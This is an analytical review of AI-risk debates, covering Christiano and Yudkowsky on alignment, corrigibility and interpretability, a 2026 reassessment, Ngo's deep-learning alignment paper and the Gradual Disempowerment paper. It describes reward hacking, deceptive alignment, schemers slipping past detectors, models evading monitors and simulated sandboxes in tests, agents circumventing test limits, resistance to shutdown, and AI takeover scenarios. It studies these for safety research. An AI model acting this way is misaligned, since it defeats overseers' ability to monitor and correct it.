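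Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises, so each new system will differ only a little from the last. He also expects the first AI systems that transform the economy to learn small tasks with quick feedback. They would then combine these skills in large projects, which would involve many people at first and fewer over time. Christiano says nobody is likely to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes, which practises safe tasks millions of times and then builds nanotechnology on its own.

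Gradual training would help a great deal, because the lessons from each system could be tested on the next. But even with small steps, at some point an AI will have a real chance of taking over for the first time. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a case where improvement is gradual until AI systems learn to generate much better training data for themselves, and then jumps. The hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people.

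### Why abilities might outrun alignment

In point 21, Yudkowsky argues that once a system's abilities start to carry over to very different situations, they will carry over further than its alignment does. His reason is that the world corrects false beliefs. A system that misunderstands physics makes bad predictions and scores badly, so training fixes the misunderstanding, and the fix helps with many other tasks. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Shah's toy version of training had the same problem with its metric M.

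Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured one simple thing, passing on genes, but never gave people the explicit goal of doing so. This made little difference for most of our history, until human abilities grew very quickly and people invented contraception and went to the Moon. He regards this as the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence, and in it alignment failed late, well after the intelligence had become general and only just before it became powerful enough to be dangerous. He also believes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find (point 22), and that alignment has no such core.

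Yudkowsky expects the same trouble with corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't even fetch coffee if somebody switches it off. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system all of arithmetic except that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might repeat the exception on familiar problems but would probably drop it on new ones. Researchers at his institute had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept being shut down but not try to cause the shutdown.

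Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers choose what to select for. If somebody had bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. He considers the institute's failure to find a formula weak evidence, because so few people have worked on the problem.

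The breeding analogy is fairer to developers, but it also has a weakness. Breeders, like the evaluators in Cotra's story about Alex, select for the behaviour they can see. A clever animal that understood the breeding programme would, like Alex, have a reason to act friendly. One commenter who otherwise agreed with almost all of Christiano's reply was unsure what to expect from the breeding experiment.

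The DeepMind team was divided on points 21 and 22. One member suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment. The team mostly agreed that corrigibility conflicts with planning for consequences, but some members thought developers could avoid building systems that plan so single-mindedly. In her interview, Krakovna split Soares's "sharp left turn", which is close to point 21, into three claims: that abilities jump suddenly, that alignment methods then stop working, and that people can't step in effectively. She said the original argument pointed to human evolution but didn't explain how such a jump would happen in a machine-learning system. That gap also weakens Yudkowsky's version, because human evolution is a single case, which can show that such a jump is possible but not how often one happens.

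### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it, which might help when the system's behaviour is misleading. "AGI Ruin" says in point 25 that nobody in 2022 had any idea what was going on inside these networks, and that charts of which words a model attends to won't show whether it was planning to kill us. It adds in point 26 that even if researchers caught a moderately strong system planning this, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that wasn't, and a less careful developer would soon catch up.

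In point 27, Yudkowsky warns against training a model to satisfy a detector of scheming. Imagine 100 possible systems, of which 50 are honest and 50 are scheming, and a detector that catches 45 of the schemers. If training discards every system the detector flags, the share of schemers falls from 50% to about 9%, but the five that remain are all ones the detector misses. Yudkowsky makes both points but emphasises the second. One DeepMind respondent thought this made it sound as if developers would certainly end up with a deceptive system, when it is unclear which kind they would get.

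Christiano agrees that interpretability is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. But he calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field", and says his position rests on general intuitions. He adds that researchers can choose how to use their tools, so an objection to one use doesn't rule out the others. Several members of the DeepMind team accepted point 26 but thought it understated the benefits. One wrote that proof that an existing prototype wanted to kill us would massively change the debate among governments and AI companies, which could increase the chance of the cooperation that Yudkowsky considers hopeless.

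### Who is making progress

The last seven points are about people. Yudkowsky argues that AI safety attracts researchers who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field can't recognise real progress. He says humanity has no plan, and a civilisation likely to survive would have had one decades ago. He also thinks reading his list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because the skill that matters is being able to write it unprompted, which nobody else had done.

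Christiano agrees that many safety projects don't address the main difficulties. But he thinks other people hadn't written such a list because it is mostly rhetoric or teaching, and he saw no reason to expect them to prioritise it. A report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten difficulties that he considers as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of them appear in both. One DeepMind respondent had already written up many of the arguments and didn't find the list especially useful, except for shocking people into action.

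Christiano's broader complaint is that Yudkowsky raises good considerations but then makes assertions much stronger than his arguments support. Christiano argued that if twenty years of thinking had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, they should produce better forecasts, and he offered to compare predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. He recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against physicists finding the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky at length, commented that Yudkowsky's intuitions were valuable but too abstract to justify such certainty. Shah, who now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that badly misaligned goals are the default, though he still thinks the danger is plausible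 enough to justify a lot of work.

Another researcher said they had privately written a list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post came out, and that it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private, and wondered whether people had been waiting for Christiano to speak first. One reader replied that the post had made them more optimistic, because they had feared that Yudkowsky knew of some new obstacle and it turned out that he didn't. The person who shared Christiano's reply on the EA Forum, in *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, agreed with it more than with anything else they had read on the subject, but noted that it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of the original, which they valued for drawing attention to the problem.

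### A reader's reassessment in 2026

In April 2026 the LessWrong user lc, who is not an alignment researcher, reread the list to see how it had held up. lc still agreed with most of the points and marked many with only a tick, but came away with a higher opinion of Christiano and a "distinctly negative" view of Yudkowsky's way of arguing.

The main criticism is that the argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", "far out-of-distribution" and "dangerous level of intelligence". AI companies say they will release slightly stronger models one after another and update their safety methods each time. Whether this can work depends on how strong a model they can build before the current methods fail. lc complains that there is no such threshold in the list, so a reader can accept every general statement and still not know whether the companies' plan will work. A DeepMind respondent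 made the same complaint in 2022 about point 2, which they said relied heavily on the phrase "sufficiently high".

The charge seems fair against Yudkowsky's certainty, but it works less well as a defence of the companies, which can't say where the limit is either. One commenter pointed out that steady progress can produce a sudden danger. Suppose a model's ability is c, with zero as the point where it could escape control, and the danger is max(c, 0). If c starts at −50 and rises by one a month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months and then begins to climb.

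lc considered a few points simply wrong. One was point 4, that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because Yudkowsky and Soares had since argued for stopping AI development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter answered that the point already allows for a complete worldwide halt, and denies only that a few big developers could hold back and be safe. That is the better reading of what Yudkowsky wrote.

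Point 8, which caused a longer argument, is that developers can't build a system that drives only red cars, because driving a blue one takes the same skill. lc thought events had refuted this, since AI companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. On this view, companies could train models to do safety work, such as spotting cheating in other models' transcripts, without making them equally good at taking over.

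Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, replied that software engineering and AI research are exactly the skills that safety researchers would prefer models not to have. He argued that specialised training can push a model only slightly ahead of its general level, and that models remain poor at the conceptual research alignment needs most. lc asked why companies wouldn't then train models only on mathematics and wait for them to become good lawyers. Habryka said such narrow training would soon stop working even for mathematics. Another commenter leaned towards lc's view because the skills of the first reasoning models had carried over to other tasks less than expected. Skills clearly spread unevenly, but lc's argument depends on the stronger claim that companies can make models good enough at alignment research before those models become dangerous. lc acknowledged that companies might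 lack the incentive to try.

lc also credited Christiano with the better forecasts. His reply had described AI systems that train on small tasks with quick feedback and work closely with people on larger projects, which lc thought was a good description of 2026, although he wrote it when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Yudkowsky often says that he can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc answered that some of the people who disagree with him had predicted the path quite well, and had cited those predictions in their arguments with him.

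Kokotajlo thought this overstated the contrast, because the group of successful forecasters was "basically just" Christiano, and the gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky was not huge. Christiano had lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had recently told Kokotajlo that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Shah objected that he and others had publicly agreed with Christiano's forecasts. He added that he would have made bad predictions if he had relied on what he understood Yudkowsky's institute to be saying, which was that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. He had found that implausible. Kokotajlo withdrew the "basically just" but maintained that nobody had predicted events precisely.

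Christiano therefore predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky how developers would build and use AI in the early 2020s. But he lowered his odds of a slow takeoff, which moved him closer to Yudkowsky on takeoff speed, the question that matters more for the list.

### How the verdicts look in December 2026

lc guessed in April that researchers would soon understand neural networks much better. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a more mixed picture from Anthropic. The company's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely, which proved difficult, towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already builds on it for monitors that it runs on real use. But the team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.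 "No idea" is now too strong a description of what researchers know, and Christiano was right that Yudkowsky had been too sure. The question in point 25, whether the system was planning to kill us, needs a more dependable answer than these tools can give.

Yudkowsky did make one checkable prediction. In September 2022, he bet on a forecasting site that researchers would probably not find, by the end of 2026, any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His bets lowered the market's probability of such a discovery to 25%. A commenter on lc's post noted that the prediction is hard to interpret, since it could also come true because the patterns inside models are simple and familiar.

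The evidence on monitoring gives Yudkowsky more support. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. This fits Yudkowsky's point 31, that people can't rely on behaviour to learn what a strategic AI wants to hide. The models were following instructions, so the tests show their abilities rather than their goals. Even so, these checks are getting weaker, and the companies' plan depends on each round of checks still working on the next model.

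lc's verdict on corrigibility came before the break-in at Hugging Face. In April lc observed that AI agents accept new instructions in the middle of a task without resisting, and that the classic failures of corrigibility hadn't appeared in practical use. The only counterexample lc could recall was an experiment from late 2024, in which Anthropic's researchers set up a scenario where they were trying to reverse a model's values. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the limits on a test in order to score better. They weren't resisting shutdown or a change of goals, so lc's observation still stands as worded, but an agent that treats its developers' restrictions as obstacles is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

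Christiano had also predicted that AI would speed up research, including alignment research, well before it became catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This rise supports Christiano's view that AI would become a useful research collaborator while people were still in charge. It also supports his warning, among the agreements, that AI's share of intellectual work could go from tiny to dominant within a few years. If the share keeps rising at a similar rate, people will have little time to use the help. The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so it doesn't settle the question lc and Habryka were arguing about, whether alignment work is speeding up as much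 as the work that makes models more capable.

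## Two essays rewritten as conference papers

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued almost entirely on the forums, but two other threat models later appeared at major peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences. Ngo (2022) posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on 11 August 2022, and a rewritten version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a version that July.

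### How ordinary training could produce a power-seeking system

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wrote for people who knew machine learning but not the arguments about misalignment. Like Cotra, he follows an imaginary system through training. In the ICLR version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) assume that developers train one large network to predict text and other data, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards behaviour that people rate highly. They argue that this would tend to give the network three dangerous properties.

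One is situationally aware reward hacking. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that learns from rewards. In an early experiment, people rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A crude trick like this is easy to catch. But a system that knows how people evaluate it could cheat only when it expects nobody to notice. Penalties, like Christiano's patches, would then leave the cheats that are hardest to spot. Some digital organisms, which are simple programs that evolve on a computer, have done something similar. They evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them and stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended.

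The next property is a misaligned goal that carries over to new situations. The ICLR paper says a system plans towards goals if it meets three conditions:

- It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
- It predicts which plans would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently picks plans that it expects to lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals.

A network could do all this without a separate planning component, and the paper leaves open to what extent existing networks do.

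If a system has the wrong goal, making it better at prediction can make its behaviour worse. Suppose it chooses between a useful plan, which it rates at 8, and a harmful one, which it mistakenly rates at 12 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The harmful plan would succeed 90% of the time, but the system estimates the chance at 50%, so it values the harmful plan at 6 and chooses the useful one. If developers correct this estimate, the value rises to 10.8 and the system switches to the harmful plan.

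Ngo and colleagues give three reasons why training might instil such goals. People may consistently reward the wrong thing, for example by rating convincing falsehoods above the truth. The system may learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number its supervisor records. Or some other goal may correlate with reward on many tasks, as acquiring resources often does. Ngo and colleagues expect capable systems to apply their goals broadly because these systems will have learned general concepts. Their example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French.

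That example also supports a more hopeful view, because it shows obedience carrying over. In the forum version, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo asked why good goals wouldn't generalise as well as bad ones. He answered that a good goal would have to generalise well enough to block every power-seeking strategy the system thought of, and that this would become harder as the system got better at finding such strategies. The main text of the ICLR paper says less about this, although it allows that a system may learn good and bad goals together. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because neither version shows which goals would end up guiding the system's behaviour.

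The last property is power-seeking. The ICLR paper makes the usual point that power helps with most goals, and also cites a theorem by Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation as its average value across many possible reward functions, and prove that the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead to high-power situations. Later work extends the result to some suboptimal systems and some that learn goals of their own. These results don't establish how often real training produces goals for which seizing power would be worthwhile.

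A diagram in the paper shows how a power-seeking system could survive training. Training rewards an action a*, but the system chooses actions using its own reward function R, which favours a different action, aR. If the system optimises only for the immediate result, it takes aR, and training changes it until it takes a*. If it plans further ahead, it takes a* throughout training, so training creates no pressure to change R. Once training ends, it can take aR. This is deceptive alignment, which requires the system to detect when training has ended and use has begun.

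### What changed between 2022 and 2024

In January 2023 Ngo announced a major rewrite with Lawrence Chan of UC Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford. The table compares the original post with the paper ICLR published.

| | Forum post, 2022 | ICLR paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | AGI systems "could learn" to deceive, pursue misaligned goals and seek power |
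| Organisation | Three phases in the training of one system | Three properties, with evidence for each |
| What a goal is | An outcome the system robustly represents as having high value | The favoured outcomes of a system that meets three conditions |
| New experiments | None | Two tests of GPT-4 |
| Ways AGIs could gain power | Main text | Mostly an appendix |
| Research directions | Main text | An appendix |

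The forum post was more of a story, told in three phases. In the first, the system learns a mixture of good and bad goals, and people gradually notice and correct its mistakes. In the second, it understands its own training and learns to deceive people. By the third, AGIs are more capable than people and can collude to mislead their overseers, so their behaviour depends mainly on how they generalise the goals they already have. The ICLR argument doesn't depend on the phases arriving in order or on several AGIs colluding.

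Ngo and his co-authors complained that earlier writing on misalignment either relied on abstract concepts or discussed deep learning "very informally". They cited Cotra's essay and Ngo's own earlier work as examples of the second. The forum post already cited a lot of machine-learning research, but it also compared human brains with those of chimpanzees and quoted a survey in which researchers' median date for AI outperforming people at everything was 2059. The main text of the ICLR paper replaces both with studies of what networks represent and how they plan.

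The new tests used GPT-4, which OpenAI released after the original post. It correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training, whereas earlier tests of other models had been inconclusive. It also correctly judged whether each of a set of news articles could have been in its pretraining data, partly by comparing dates in the articles with the date its data ended. When the researchers removed the dates, it could use other clues. The paper notes that this tested only whether GPT-4 could spot text from outside its pretraining data. Recognising a recent news story is much easier than telling a realistic test from real use, so the result supports only a small part of the argument about deception.

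Much of the abstract's more cautious wording predates the conference's review. In an abstract from before the ICLR version, Ngo and colleagues had already replaced "will likely" with "could learn", though they still called the goals "very undesirable". In the September 2023 abstract, they wrote only that the goals might conflict with human interests. But they still wrote in the main text of the ICLR version that AGIs trained with RLHF "will likely" learn to plan towards misaligned goals.

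Other changes do seem specific to the conference. The authors revised the longer arXiv version on 19 March 2024, a few weeks before ICLR met. Its abstract still warns that misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world", and its main text has a section on research directions. The ICLR abstract has no such warning and calls the systems "hypothetical". The authors apparently hadn't changed their minds about the danger, since they were still publishing the stronger abstract on arXiv.

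The ICLR version also contains a sentence, missing from the longer one, saying that the paper mainly offers "conceptual analysis of existing findings", as is typical of position papers at the conference. The sentence begins "As a note for this reviewed manuscript", so it reads like an answer to a reviewer who wanted new results. But the main text still says that deploying power-seeking AGIs would be an "unacceptable risk", even if nobody can predict how they would gain control.

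### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI improved steadily and no group of AIs planned to take over. Their account has no equivalent of Ngo's single, secretly misaligned system. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work and thought, so they can't neglect people completely without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

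In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century. A café sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, most of their income would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to provide what people want. Workers might not see this coming, because in a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

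Governments need people too, for taxes, labour, military service and everyday compliance with the law. The paper cites historians and political scientists who think these needs pushed states towards mass education and wider political rights. AI might weaken the public's bargaining position. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, so that a strike by half the workforce costs it 30%. If AI reduces wage taxes' share of revenue to 4%, the same strike costs it 2%. People might still have the vote, but a government that ignored them would lose much less.

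Culture is a less obvious case. The paper describes ideas and customs as spreading from person to person, with the more contagious ones spreading further. Many harmful ideas spread this way, but an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human followers. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations and journalists wrote about it, so text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. An unrelated model from Meta would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

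A loss in one domain can also weaken protections in the others. For example, voters could ask their government to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money for lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies won, they would replace more workers and have still more to spend. The same pressures drive the production web, but here they also work through politics and culture.

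"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of the problem. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either outcome, and making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

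That last claim reopens the disagreement between Critch and Christiano about whether aligned AI could still lead to disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had tried to make a similar case with little success, welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calling it a good paper "finally". The forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* treats the paper as further grounding for Christiano's story of going out with a whimper.

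### A blunter title at ICML

ICML published the paper as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. "Position" marks it as part of the conference's position paper track. It is 11 pages long in the proceedings.

The abstract changed very little. For instance, the conference version replaces "human interests" with "human preferences" in one place and rewords a sentence about AI pursuing bad incentives more aggressively. It keeps the conclusion that people could lose their influence irreversibly and that this would be an existential catastrophe. The new title is stronger than the original subtitle, "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", because it says outright that humanity faces the risk.

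Ngo's essay had to change much more to become a conference paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* was more formal than most of the forum essays from the start, with six authors, academic references and a numbered argument. The position-paper track may also have been more welcoming to a strong claim. The comparison therefore can't show that ICML is more tolerant than ICLR, but it does show that a threat model can appear at a major conference with the catastrophe still in its title.

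### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson published the most detailed forum criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in August 2025, after the conference. He described it as "very rough" notes after a couple of days with the paper. He liked the paper's point about culture, but thought that every convincing version of the threat either needed misaligned AI or ended with a few people holding most of the power. He could imagine everyone losing power after researchers had solved alignment, but guessed this was ten times less likely than either of the other two outcomes.

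Davidson pointed out that some people who stopped earning wages would still own shares, land or computers, and AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them. If an AI earned $100 and spent $99 on computing time, it would keep $1 and the owners of the computers would collect $99. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and distribute the money. He expected people who kept their wealth to keep most of their cultural influence too, because even if AI produced nearly all films and books, people would still choose which ones to pay for.

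He found it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people might run the leading countries and AI companies, and he thought a group that small ought to be able to reach an agreement. Like Shulman in the production web debate, he expected honest AI advisers to warn them in time. He also questioned whether handing decisions to AI was bad, because well-aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than we are. Because the danger would develop slowly, he thought most of the work on it could wait until people could see it happening.

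Kulveit replied that much depended on what "aligned" meant. If it meant that an AI did roughly what its developer wanted and approved of, he thought the argument still worked. He expected a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, which isn't the same as serving the people nominally in charge of it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king has little say in how much people pay or where the money goes. Kulveit also thought economists were wrong to treat people's preferences as fixed. If AI produced most of our culture, it would help shape what we wanted to buy.

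Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, a revolt deposed James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. The closest parallel would be AI seizing a few countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is the familiar story of sudden takeover. The same reader thought culture was a better parallel. French aristocrats enjoyed Voltaire's attacks on them because nobody on their side was as witty. With AI, however, a group that controlled only 1% of the systems producing culture might still make its case about as entertainingly as everyone else.

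I think the most persuasive reply concerned property. Davidson had asked why property rights would matter more after automation than they do now. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If everyone lives on investments or government payments, everyone is in the pensioner's position. This supports the idea that most people would become very vulnerable, but it does less to show that the people who control the government would lose power too.

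A co-author complained that Davidson had examined the economy on its own, when the paper's main concern was how the three domains affect one another. Davidson asked why the domains wouldn't help keep each other good, given that they start out that way. The paper's answer is that AI reduces the need for people in all three domains at once, so each is weaker just when the others need its support. But the paper doesn't estimate how strong this pressure would be compared with laws, existing wealth and people's desire to stay in charge. Without such an estimate, we can't say whether the domains would keep each other good or make each other worse.

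The co-author also suggested how leaders might knowingly give up control. One leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar deals. The co-author worried more that safer systems might perform worse, so competition would stop people from using them even after researchers had learned to build them. Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, but thought this described the danger better than a loop between economy, culture and state did.

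He also tried to make the strongest opposing case. Companies might sell AI that flattered its users because users preferred it to AI that told them unwelcome truths, and the companies might come to believe their own advertising. Nobody would then get the warning that his argument about leaders relied on. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

Davidson's central criticism is sound. The paper gives good reasons to expect most people to lose bargaining power, but much weaker reasons to expect everyone to lose it if AI actually serves whoever controls it. Still, permanent rule by a few people would be a disaster for everyone else and might count as an existential catastrophe.

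### Wealth and independence

Ngo's March 2026 forum post *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* bears on this dispute, though it doesn't discuss the disempowerment paper. He argues that many people around him rely too heavily on economic reasoning. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability to survive and carry out your plans even when others act against you. He says economists usually ask what happens if conditions change a little, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, American companies cut costs by moving factories abroad, but this left even military supply chains dependent on China.

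The same distinction applies to Davidson's investors. Someone with a large portfolio and no useful skills may be comfortable as long as the courts enforce their property rights. Their wealth is weak evidence of what they could do if the government or the AI systems managing their money stopped cooperating.

But Ngo makes only a general argument. He lists several economic ideas about AGI, including paying AI systems to cooperate, and mostly leaves readers to work out what is wrong with them. He also admits that economic thinkers correctly predicted how widely people would use AI and how much they would invest in it. One explanation he offers is that economic reasoning works best while institutions are stable, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that they will remain so. One reader found the post persuasive but wasn't sure what it had persuaded them of, and several others objected that economists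 have studied trust, threats and commitments for decades.

### Disempowerment as a research topic

Academics have since taken up parts of the disempowerment argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models now. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams got more done but their work fitted human values less well, important work could start to drift from those values while people were still nominally doing it. The paper distinguishes this from the lasting, society-wide loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

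*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical model of one person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified notation, it measures their loss at time t as

D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

Here V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without the adviser, and E[V(t)] is what they can expect to achieve after relying on it. If the first is 10 and the second is 7, they have lost 3. Both values measure achievement against what the person wanted at the start. The paper leaves the possibility that the adviser changes what they want for later work. Kulveit's reply to Davidson about culture was largely about that possibility, so the model covers only part of the problem.

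Other authors have questioned the paper's basic picture. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts it among several accounts of humans losing control, but finds the wider literature divided over what the phrase means. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption may not hold, because a society that was losing jobs and political influence might well disrupt the AI industry before the process was complete.

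### What conversion gained and lost

As a conference paper, Ngo's essay gained a definition of goals that other researchers can apply to real networks, closer links to existing experiments, and two small tests. Its argument also became easier to dispute one step at a time. For example, a reader can accept that models detect when people are testing them and still doubt that they form lasting goals. Ngo and his coauthors asked for experiments on when situational awareness and power-seeking emerge. Research on evaluation awareness and reward hacking, described above with Cotra's essay, has since begun to provide them.

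Most of what the rewrite lost was in the risk model. The ICLR paper explains in detail how training might produce a dangerous system, but a reader who skips the appendices learns little about how that system would cause a catastrophe. In Shah's terms, the forum post was meant to cover both the development model and the risk model, while the conference version is mostly about the development model. The abstract also became more cautious. "Could learn" is easier to defend than "will likely", but someone who reads only the abstract won't find out that the authors still think misaligned goals are likely.

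*Gradual Disempowerment* lost less when it became a conference paper. It kept its conclusion and was accepted at ICML, a leading conference. It still lacks much of a development model, since it applies to almost any AI that can replace people cheaply, and it has no story as concrete as the production web. Davidson wanted to know what choices would cause the leaders of the United States, China and the AI companies to lose power. That gap was already there in January 2025, before the conversion, and the ICML version didn't fill it. The best attempts to fill it are in the comments under Davidson's post, which someone who finds the paper through the conference proceedings is unlikely to see.

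## Why machine-learning conferences rarely take such essays

Apart from Ngo's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, most of the threat models described above stayed on the forums, and the main track of a machine-learning conference would probably have rejected them. Main tracks publish finished research, and an account of how a system nobody has built might cause a catastrophe rarely includes a new method, theorem or experiment that a reviewer could check.

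### What reviewers look for

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the field's three leading conferences, alongside ICML and ICLR. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported, for example by theory or experiments, and whether the work is complete. They also consider whether others will build on the work and how it differs from earlier work. Ideally, an expert could reproduce the results from the paper alone. Authors don't have to invent a method, since NeurIPS also counts new insight into existing methods as original.

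*What failure looks like* would do well on only one of these tests, because many people have built on it. It has no results to reproduce, and Christiano says near the top that none of its concerns are new. Nobody could have tested its main claims in 2019, since they are about a society that has already handed much of its policing and defence to AI. The production web has the same problem. Critch's evidence that the ending is robust consists of four stories, and a reviewer has no way to measure how often the world economy would end that way.

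NeurIPS lets authors choose a contribution type, and two of the types seem better suited to these essays. Theory papers need no experiments, but reviewers check their proofs. That category suits Turner and colleagues' theorem about power, but not the wider claim that ordinary training will produce systems that seize power. "Concept & Feasibility" is for highly original ideas that are too big to validate in one paper. Even here, NeurIPS expects strong support for the claims and evaluations that show why the idea matters, and it leaves half-supported ideas to workshops.

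An author could instead test a single step of a threat model, such as whether models detect when they are being tested. This would make a normal conference paper but leave out the argument connecting that step to a catastrophe, which was the reason for writing the essay.

Conferences also have plenty of conventional papers to choose from. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, or 24.5%.

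### How conference authors rated the arguments

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a small pilot study of what machine-learning researchers think of these arguments when they do read them. From a random selection of people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, 28 worked through eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the overall ranking and the session in which participants read or watched each piece.

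| Rank | Material | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think about AI risk | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay on why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment research | 5 |
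| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 3 |

In their written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Most of these preferences match what conference reviewers look for. Participants don't seem to have minded informality, since Steinhardt's first-placed piece is a set of blog posts.

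The ranking is shaky, though. One reader checked the gap between first and second place on the question of how much people liked each piece. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, which gives

t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06
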